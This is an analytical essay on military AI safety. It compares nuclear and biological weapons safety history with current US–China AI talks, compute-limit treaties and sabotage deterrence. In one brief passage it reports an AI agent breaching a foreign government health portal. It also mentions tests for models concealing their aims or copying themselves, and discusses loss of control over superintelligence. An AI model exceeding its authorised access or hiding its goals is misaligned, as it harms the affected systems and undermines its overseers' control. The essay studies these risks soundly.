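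Such help can also be interrupted. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Department of Energy reviewed all its contracts with Anthropic after Trump banned the company's technology over an unrelated dispute. Anthropic had promised to share its approach to the nuclear filter with other developers through an industry body. If it did, those developers could build similar filters whatever happened to the original partnership, though they would still need the NNSA's list of warning signs.

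Safeguards against misuse are the easiest safety research to keep apart from weapons work. A filter that blocks questions about bomb design is no use to Los Alamos, which already has the designs and runs its models on its own network. The Pentagon treats a model's refusals as a defect, and an appeals court has accepted that such refusals can make a supplier a security risk. Removing weapons knowledge from a model's training data separates safety research from weapons work further. Ball and Hackemann class this as the deepest kind of change, because a model cannot repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later. The removal hinders a terrorist group, which would have to find the information first, more than a weapons laboratory, which could supply it from its own archives.

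Tests of dangerous capabilities are much harder to separate from weapons work. NIST's centre often tests models without their safeguards, and people from other agencies take part. When such a test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, the developer learns that the model needs better protection, but an intelligence agency also learns that it is worth having. The National Security Agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos against foreign networks within weeks of the model's restricted release.

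## What nuclear and biological weapons programmes show about safety spending in an arms race

People who think military strength and safety research support each other need examples of armed forces that made their weapons safer while competing with a rival. Critics of arms competition need cases in which competition delayed safety work or cancelled its effect. Advocates of speed can accept either kind of case, as long as the armed forces found and fixed faults before a disaster.

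### Locks and one-point safety

A nuclear weapon must always work when a president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. The two aims conflict, because any switch that prevents an accidental explosion could also fail and prevent an intended one. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, calls this the "Always/Never" problem in the history *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

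Early American bombs avoided much of the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the armed forces moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which have the nuclear material permanently inside. These were quicker to use and safer to handle, but a crash could now, in principle, cause a nuclear explosion. To gain readiness, the armed forces had given up a simple safety measure before engineers had an adequate replacement.

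A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. It protects against use by thieves, allies or rogue officers, but not against crashes. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that members of Congress who toured Europe in December 1960 criticised American custody of weapons assigned to allied units. President Kennedy then stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. The National Security Archive reports that American officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or "a psychotic" might try to fire one. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American units, and accepted the extra cost (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

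The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Sandia's engineers had called the device a "prescribed action link", but it was renamed "permissive action link" (PAL), partly to placate the military. PALs spread slowly outside NATO. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit them to Minuteman missiles until it had a feasibility report, and the Navy did not fit them to its submarine missiles at any point in the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the Minuteman launch code to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this, and Bellovin (2004) argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused PALs with other control systems.

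The locks also made it easier to deploy more weapons. Once Kennedy had a plan for the locks, shipments to Europe resumed, and the American stockpile there grew to about 7,000 weapons by the end of the decade. This resembles risk compensation, although each weapon was harder to misuse.

One-point safety limits the risk of a nuclear explosion in a crash or fire. To produce a nuclear explosion, a warhead's conventional explosives must compress the core evenly, which requires precise timing. An accident is more likely to set them off at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. Designers were working towards this in the 1950s, with mixed results. According to Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion*, a 1957 test called Pascal-A had a yield equivalent to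 55 tons of TNT, or about 30,000 times the limit.

Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, made the one-in-a-million figure a requirement in March 1968. He also capped the chance of a nuclear explosion caused by faulty components at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Earlier standards had often given odds without a unit, such as per year or per accident. If "one in a million" had meant per weapon per year, a stockpile of 30,000 weapons would have had a 3 per cent chance of an accidental explosion each year, and about a 59 per cent chance over 30 years.

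Officers who worried about reliability had some evidence for their concern. To make the W47 warhead for Polaris submarines one-point safe, designers put a metal wire in its core that a motor withdrew during arming. The wire became brittle with age and could jam. By one estimate from the mid-1960s, three quarters of the warheads of the later model would have failed to explode.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

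On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute. Three of its four safety mechanisms failed or operated as they would in a real attack, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia's Parker Jones later pointed out that short circuits and human error had set the same kind of switch to the wrong position on other flights. The second bomb broke up on impact. According to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, the impact moved its switch to "armed" but also damaged contacts the bomb needed to explode.

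In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and American forces removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Neither accident produced a nuclear explosion. This outcome is consistent with good one-point design, but six bombs are far too few to confirm a one-in-a-million standard.

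The Pentagon ended airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, the day after the Thule crash. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had tried to end it after Palomares, but the Joint Chiefs persuaded him to keep a few flights. By 1968 the United States relied more on missiles, so stopping the flights reduced its military strength only slightly. Ending airborne alert was probably the largest single reduction in the risk of a bomber accident, and it needed no new technology.

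Technical improvements took longer. After 1968, Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon components and found that many behaved in ways nobody had predicted. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers displayed the results to visiting officials in a "burned board room". They then developed a design with three main protections:

- Barriers isolate the detonators from stray electricity.
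- A "strong link" in the barrier lets power through only after it receives a complex signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- A "weak link", a part the weapon needs in order to explode, fails in a fire before the barriers do.

Only half the stockpile had this design by 1990. Sandia formally challenged the safety of bombs on alert aircraft in 1974, according to Stevens, but some weapons that fell short of the 1968 standards stayed on alert until 1990. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were reluctant to pay for changes to existing weapons.

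Kennedy ordered the locks about 18 months after Congress raised the problem. The locks gave him more control over his own forces and allies, and he provided the money and overruled the Joint Chiefs. The later improvements protected against an accident that had never happened, and paying for them would have taken money from programmes the armed forces wanted more. Weaver finds that attention did not shift from the Soviet threat to modernisation and a smaller stockpile until the Cold War was ending.

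### Sagan's argument and the explosion that never came

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that more safety devices and stricter procedures could not make nuclear forces reliably safe. Armed forces have goals besides safety, especially readiness, and people who report a mistake may damage their careers. Commanders therefore have reason to hide errors or blame individuals, and secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting the problems. Extra safeguards can also make a system so complicated that nobody foresees how its parts will interact.

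Thule was one of Sagan's main examples. To guard against false alarms, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the base's early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. If the bomber had crashed into the radar and its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in a Soviet attack, and could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

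Sagan also described recurring errors. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone was running a test tape. In November 1979 a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack.

Defenders of the safety system reply that the United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Weapons survived fires, crashes and a missile explosion in Arkansas in 1980, and officers recognised the false warnings in time. On this view, several imperfect safeguards worked together as intended.

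The reply has some merit, but the record is too short to show that the weapons met the official standard. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 9 per cent per accident, or 90,000 times Walske's limit. Many of the early accidents also involved bombs without their cores, so they provide little evidence about sealed weapons.

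Weaver's history supports Sagan on overconfidence. Military spokesmen called an accidental explosion "essentially impossible" when designers did not yet know how their switches behaved in a fire. But it also counts against a stronger version of Sagan's argument, that organisations cannot learn. Sandia set up a department to look for faults in its own designs, found them, and eventually got many fixed. Its staff had two advantages that a weapons buyer usually lacks. They spent whole careers on the same stockpile, and they did not command the forces that would lose readiness.

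### Safety measures shared with a rival

American officials had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In the early 1960s they publicly described the idea of permissive action links (PALs), and American scientists explained it to Soviet colleagues, but the United States did not share its designs.

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why such cooperation sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It finds that sharing complicated safety technology requires close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information (as summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz, 2025). The principle of a coded lock is easy to explain, but fitting one to a warhead means discussing how that warhead arms. The United States declined to share the technology with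 China in the 1990s. After 2001 it spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons, mostly on training and equipment, but again withheld the locks. Weaver also cautions that a safer design might let an adversary keep its weapons at higher readiness.

Cooperation went much further after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar won approval to use Pentagon money to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme typically received about $400 million a year, or some $8 billion over two decades. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy over 900 land-based long-range missiles, almost 700 submarine-launched missiles and 33 submarines. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. The $8 billion is about a fifth of what 12 American nuclear programmes received in fiscal year 2026, before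 adjusting for inflation.

Critics in Congress complained that American money for Nunn–Lugar freed Russian money for new weapons. Existing treaties would also have required Russia to scrap some of the missiles, though probably more slowly. A more serious problem with the example is that Russia accepted foreign inspectors and contractors when it was poor and no longer saw the United States as an immediate enemy. It let the original agreement lapse in 2013, and most of the remaining cooperation ended soon afterwards. The programme is good evidence that safety money can achieve a great deal after an arms race, but little can be inferred from it about what rivals will accept during one.

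### The Soviet biological programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspection system. Soviet leaders took advantage of this to expand their own programme, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. They created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian work, and had anthrax, plague and smallpox prepared for use in war. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well.

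In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it before production resumed. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The plant had safety equipment, but secrecy kept doctors from learning what they were treating and hid the programme's existence from other countries. The case fits Sagan's argument better than any American nuclear accident does.

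Advocates of faster AI development warn that one country's restraint may not restrain its rival, and the history of biological weapons supports them. But the United States lost little when it stopped developing biological weapons, since it could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. A country that fell behind in AI for cyber operations might have no such substitute.

### American biodefence after 2001

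In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Civilian biodefence funding rose from about $600 million in fiscal year 2001 to more than $5 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that the number of American laboratories at the highest biosafety level had grown from five before the attacks to 15, including planned ones. No federal agency was responsible for tracking how many high-containment laboratories the country had or needed.

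Critics argued that this growth increased the danger it was supposed to reduce, because more laboratories meant more people who could make a mistake or misuse a pathogen. If the number of laboratories tripled, each would have to become three times safer to keep the total risk of a serious escape from rising. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, but he died before a trial and a scientific review later found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that staff at one of its sites had for years sent out live anthrax that they believed was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories were eventually found to have received it.

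Rivals may also mistake defence for preparation to attack. To test a vaccine or detector, scientists may need to make a dangerous strain and study how it spreads through the air, which a weapons programme would do too. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to produce a more potent anthrax strain, both for defence. The same year the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention. Nunn–Lugar money had improved public health laboratories in Ukraine, and in 2022 Russia accused the United States of using them to develop weapons. United Nations officials said they knew of no such programme.

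Supporters of defensive research reply that nobody can prepare for a pathogen without studying it, and that vaccines make an attack less worthwhile. Their best evidence is a safer smallpox vaccine that the American government paid for as protection against terrorism, and that health services used against the mpox outbreak of 2022. The convention allows protective research. The Soviet Union also expanded its weapons programme after the Americans had closed theirs, so giving up defensive work would not guarantee restraint by other countries.

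The reply justifies vaccines, detectors and hospital preparation better than it justifies making new or more dangerous strains. A vaccine is hard to use as a weapon, and a government can publish what it has bought. AI safety work has a similar division between filters against misuse and tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many warn that AI is software with many uses, that companies control much of its development, and that governments cannot easily monitor it. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, because explaining why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The two features of nuclear weapons that matter most for safety spending are that the owner suffers much of the harm from an accident and that engineers can say in advance what "safe" means.

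| AI system | Does the owner bear the cost of an accident? | Can engineers define a safe state in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone working beside its own troops | Largely | Mostly: disarm and land |
| Missile interceptor | Largely | No: firing and failing to fire can both be disastrous |
| Targeting aid for strikes abroad | Partly; foreign civilians bear the worst of it | Partly: make no recommendation |
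| Chatbot that helps a terrorist | Only a small part | Partly: refuse, unless someone removes the safeguards |
| Superintelligence | Yes, along with everyone else | Nobody yet knows how |

Even the risk of accidents at home did not guarantee that nuclear states would quickly make their weapons safer. The Goldsboro accident happened on American soil, yet safety improvements took decades, and Spain and Greenland were left with contamination from American bombs. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could likewise push a state to build superintelligence before it had adequate controls. Developers have even less incentive to prevent misuse of commercial models, because most of the victims would be neither the developers nor their customers.

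The second condition fails more often. A nuclear weapon that does nothing is safe, so engineers could design its parts to leave it inert when they fail. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that developers often do not specify exactly what an AI system is for. Even a refusal may be dangerous if soldiers are relying on an answer. Nuclear command systems must pass on genuine orders and never invent one. Writing about these systems in *Is AI “Worth the Squeeze” for NC3?*, Fishberg (2025) contrasts the AI industry's haste with the military's lingering doubts about trust and safety.

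A coded lock could still be useful for AI, since it might keep a captured drone from arming, or a stolen model from running on hardware that its owner controls. But it would not make an authorised user's model behave well, just as a PAL would not have helped at Goldsboro. Unlike a warhead, a model can also be copied without its lock, and the lock would not stop a thief who did that.

Sandia's engineers had little accident data and could not test enough warheads to demonstrate a one-in-a-million risk, so they relied on physics, such as the temperature at which a weak link fails. They then multiplied the failure probabilities of protections that fail independently. Safeguards built on similar AI models may not fail independently, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model will misbehave, though interpretability research might eventually supply part of one.

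Warhead designs also stay in service much longer than AI models. They last for decades, so a fault that engineers identified in 1970 was still worth fixing in 1990. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models, a safety improvement that took 20 years would arrive long after the model it was meant for had been replaced.

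## Whether rivals can cooperate on safety while they arm

Critics of arms competition want limits that both sides can verify, which requires rivals to cooperate while they are still competing. Most American help with securing Soviet weapons, however, came after the Cold War. Advocates of speed have a stronger case if no agreement with China is reliable, because any slowdown would then be one-sided. Those who think military strength and safety research support each other need less cooperation, since rivals could warn each other of dangerous accidents while continuing to arm.

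### China's safety policy and its military plans

In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control, and the next month China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable models. A safety framework published by a Chinese national standards committee in September 2024 lists loss of control among the dangers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

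China has no close equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It mainly represents them abroad. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for AI, and his government offered to host a new international organisation in Shanghai, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025).

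China's government also wants its armed forces to fight with AI. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent" warfare, and in October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, thinks the Chinese military wants AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Hegseth wants American forces to use AI for much the same purpose.

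Chinese officials reconcile arming with cooperation on safety by distinguishing defence from the pursuit of military dominance. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, they accepted that countries may develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence. They asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and to keep weapons under human control.

China defines a forbidden weapon very narrowly. Its 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it kills, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it attacks indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that picks its own targets lacks one of these features if an operator can recall it. Chinese diplomats also said that year they would support a ban on using such weapons, but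 not on developing them.

Some Chinese military writers have practical reasons for caution. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of their articles and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. But the Chinese armed forces have published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell whether these worries affect what the military buys.

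Chinese scholars are fairly optimistic about working with the United States. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a comment from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But when American executives called for slower development in September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

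### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have made three announcements about keeping AI under control, and they put less in writing each time the subject came closer to conventional weapons.

| | In writing | Only reported | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No further detail | That both governments endorsed the principle |
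| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | The channel would cover national security incidents | That both governments announced the same two steps |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's summary: keep AI under human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Nothing about military systems |

In Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement and a Chinese summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

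The promise required little of either country, since neither is known to have wanted a computer to launch its missiles. It also doesn't cover AI that interprets radar signals or recommends a response, where an error is more likely. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to tell how much a program had influenced a leader's decision. Neither side slowed its nuclear programme in return. The Pentagon had estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030.

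The September 2026 agreement is more practical. The White House's account of the dialogue and the incident channel matches the one in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it and had already held a first session, China's Commerce Ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

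The United States and China had not said when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. He said the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the work. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. An OpenAI agent has already breached an Australian government health portal, and a similar accident could plausibly happen in China.

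玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, wanted the next session to cover similar topics. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it proposed a shared definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for a side that fails to report one. It also wanted other countries to have a say.

Trump accepted the channel but little else. As the summit ended, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead should not open up its technology. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that three days later he said he did not want to govern AI together with Xi because that would hold back American companies. Bessent was more hopeful, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*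 (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Neither the White House nor the Chinese government put the military agreement in a written statement. In his published remarks, Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control" but did not mention armed forces (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

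Bessent's two phrases would have very different effects. If humans must take part in *any* military decision, the automatic guns that many navies have had for decades to shoot down incoming missiles would break the rule. If the rule covers only *major* actions, a general could approve an offensive once and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American government has not explained whether approving the whole operation would be enough. Both countries could therefore keep buying nearly everything they already plan to buy.

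The two governments planned another session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. Neither appears to have published any results by early December. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Votes, summits and the Geneva talks

Most countries want rules on autonomous weapons, but the countries most likely to build them in large numbers have not accepted binding rules. The votes and summits below are a rough guide to how the positions of the three largest nuclear powers have changed. The summits are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain meetings, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

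| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN General Assembly, December 2023 (152 to 4, with 11 abstentions) | For | Abstained | Against |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN First Committee, November 2025 (156 to 5, with 8 abstentions) | Against | Abstained | Against |
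| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The General Assembly's resolutions and the summit texts are not binding, but support from the major powers still shrank. About 60 countries signed the summit text in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña did the same there. The United States, which had promoted voluntary standards under Biden, moved from supporting the UN resolution to opposing it under Trump.

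The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but not to make it binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on firm rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several meetings (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

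The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. If each of the 128 parties had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, at least one would object about 72 per cent of the time. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997. They would probably get stricter rules, but rivals might stay out, which is what worries a government in an arms race. The United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine treaty.

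Russian and Chinese arms control officials met in Moscow in November 2025 to discuss military AI, including the Geneva negotiations, according to TASS's *Россия и КНР провели консультации по военному применению ИИ*. The Russian Foreign Ministry reported a high level of mutual understanding but no commitments.

The European Union's binding AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of force. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a company that sells the same model to a bank and an army must follow the Act for the bank. An army system that moves to civilian work also comes under the Act. Civilians may therefore benefit from safety documents that soldiers have no right to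 see. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence, so the Geneva talks are the main place where European governments could accept common limits on military AI.

### A verified limit on AI development

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted the most detailed plan for restraint that rivals could check. The institute is an American research group that fears losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would stop the largest training runs while people kept using existing AI. Because the members would not trust each other, most of the plan concerns inspection:

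1. Members ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would begin at roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4.
2. Each member finds its AI chips and moves any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared data centre.
3. Inspectors count the chips and check what they are computing. They also watch chip factories, so that every new chip enters the records.
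4. Members outlaw research that would get around the limit. They look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services, and can demand to inspect a suspicious site.

The plan concentrates on chips because even a cluster big enough to reach the ban's threshold quickly would be hard to find. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the threshold, and a cluster of 1,000 would take about a month. The larger cluster would draw only about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes. Satellites would have trouble finding it among ordinary warehouses, so inspectors would need to know where the chips went after they left the factory.

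Tracking China's AI chips is becoming harder. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy because they are building their own. American export records do not cover chips made in China, so inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories, and Chinese inspectors would expect the same access to American suppliers.

The main technical objection to limiting computing is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the same limit would allow more dangerous models every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips. They think the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that new methods could weaken it. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a few researchers with a good idea are much harder to detect than a data centre.

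Armies could keep most of their weapons under this agreement. The software that steers a drone needs far less computing than the limit allows, so the agreement would restrain the race to superintelligence without ending the arms race. But inspectors would have to enter military data centres, or governments could hide forbidden training there. The Pentagon would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into the government-owned centres it wants to build.

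Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. In September 2026, both leaders of the proposed coalition rejected a slowdown. If the race is a trust dilemma, good inspection could help create that will, but it would not sway a president who simply wants to win.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that does not require a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier, at the time. They argue that if one country tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could secretly corrupt a training run, hack a data centre's power or cooling, or bomb the building. The three writers expect this threat to deter each country from trying.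 They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attacks on AI projects as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the danger already exists and that governments should make it more predictable. Under their plan, governments would state what kind of project would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to prevent a mistaken strike. The plan also calls for more American production of chips and drones, so it combines restraint over superintelligence with ordinary military competition.

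Critics' main objection is that a government may not know when to attack, because a rival's progress towards superintelligence, unlike a missile launch, may look like a better chatbot until very late. Suppose, for illustration, that a country would gain five times as much from winning as it would lose if its project were sabotaged. The threat then deters it only if sabotage has more than about an 83 per cent chance of stopping the project. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of noticing in time and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding when they attack, their overall chance of stopping it is only 56 per cent, too low to deter the country.

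Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that spies, leaks and the size of these projects would give rivals plenty of information, and that deterrence has never required certainty. The recognisable danger point they suggest is AI that carries out AI research with little human help, and so improves itself very quickly.

Repeated attacks would strengthen their case. With three independent chances to notice and sabotage the project, the rivals in the example would stop it about 91 per cent of the time. But each attack also adds to the risk of war, and the target could respond by hiding or spreading out its computers. The proposed danger point also doesn't seem to have deterred anyone so far. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were openly working to automate AI research, and neither the American nor the Chinese government appears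 to have said publicly how much automation would justify an attack.

Sabotage might work better to enforce an agreement than to replace one. Inspectors would reduce the risk of attacking the wrong project, and the threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to admit them. Until there is an agreement, Wang's position shows how hard it is to stay out of the race. He is now the chief AI officer of Meta, which builds frontier models, though he wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a vastly superior intelligence.

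### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint work in different areas of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable. A tamper-proof seal for a server, or a way to prove how many chips took part in a calculation, does not make a drone more accurate. The September incident channel is also low in risk, because one side can warn the other about a runaway agent without explaining how the agent works.

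Rivals can share test methods more safely than test results. American and Chinese researchers could both use a test of whether a model conceals its aims or tries to copy itself. If the United States also shared its results from testing a new model's hacking skills, China would learn what American spies might soon be able to do. Bessent's planned exchange on testing before release could cover methods and leave out such results. The same distinction applies to filters against terrorism. The NNSA could describe how it helped Anthropic build a nuclear classifier without revealing the detailed list of warning signs, which could help someone evade the filter or fill gaps in a weapons design.

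Armed forces have good reason to keep some safety work, such as the findings of DARPA's SABER programme, to themselves. Records of when a targeting system fails are just as sensitive, because they show the enemy which weather, terrain or camouflage to use.

Deciding whether to share alignment and reliability research is harder, because the research can make any army's AI more obedient. Researchers already publish much of it, so a formal exchange would often add little to a rival's weapons. Before sharing the rest, a government could ask whom a rival's failure would hurt. The United States gains nothing in a war if Chinese drones hit their targets more reliably, but it gains a great deal if Chinese early-warning software does not mistake a flock of birds for American missiles. The two countries could compare ways of checking such warnings, and rules for when an officer must distrust the software,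 without showing each other their radar data.
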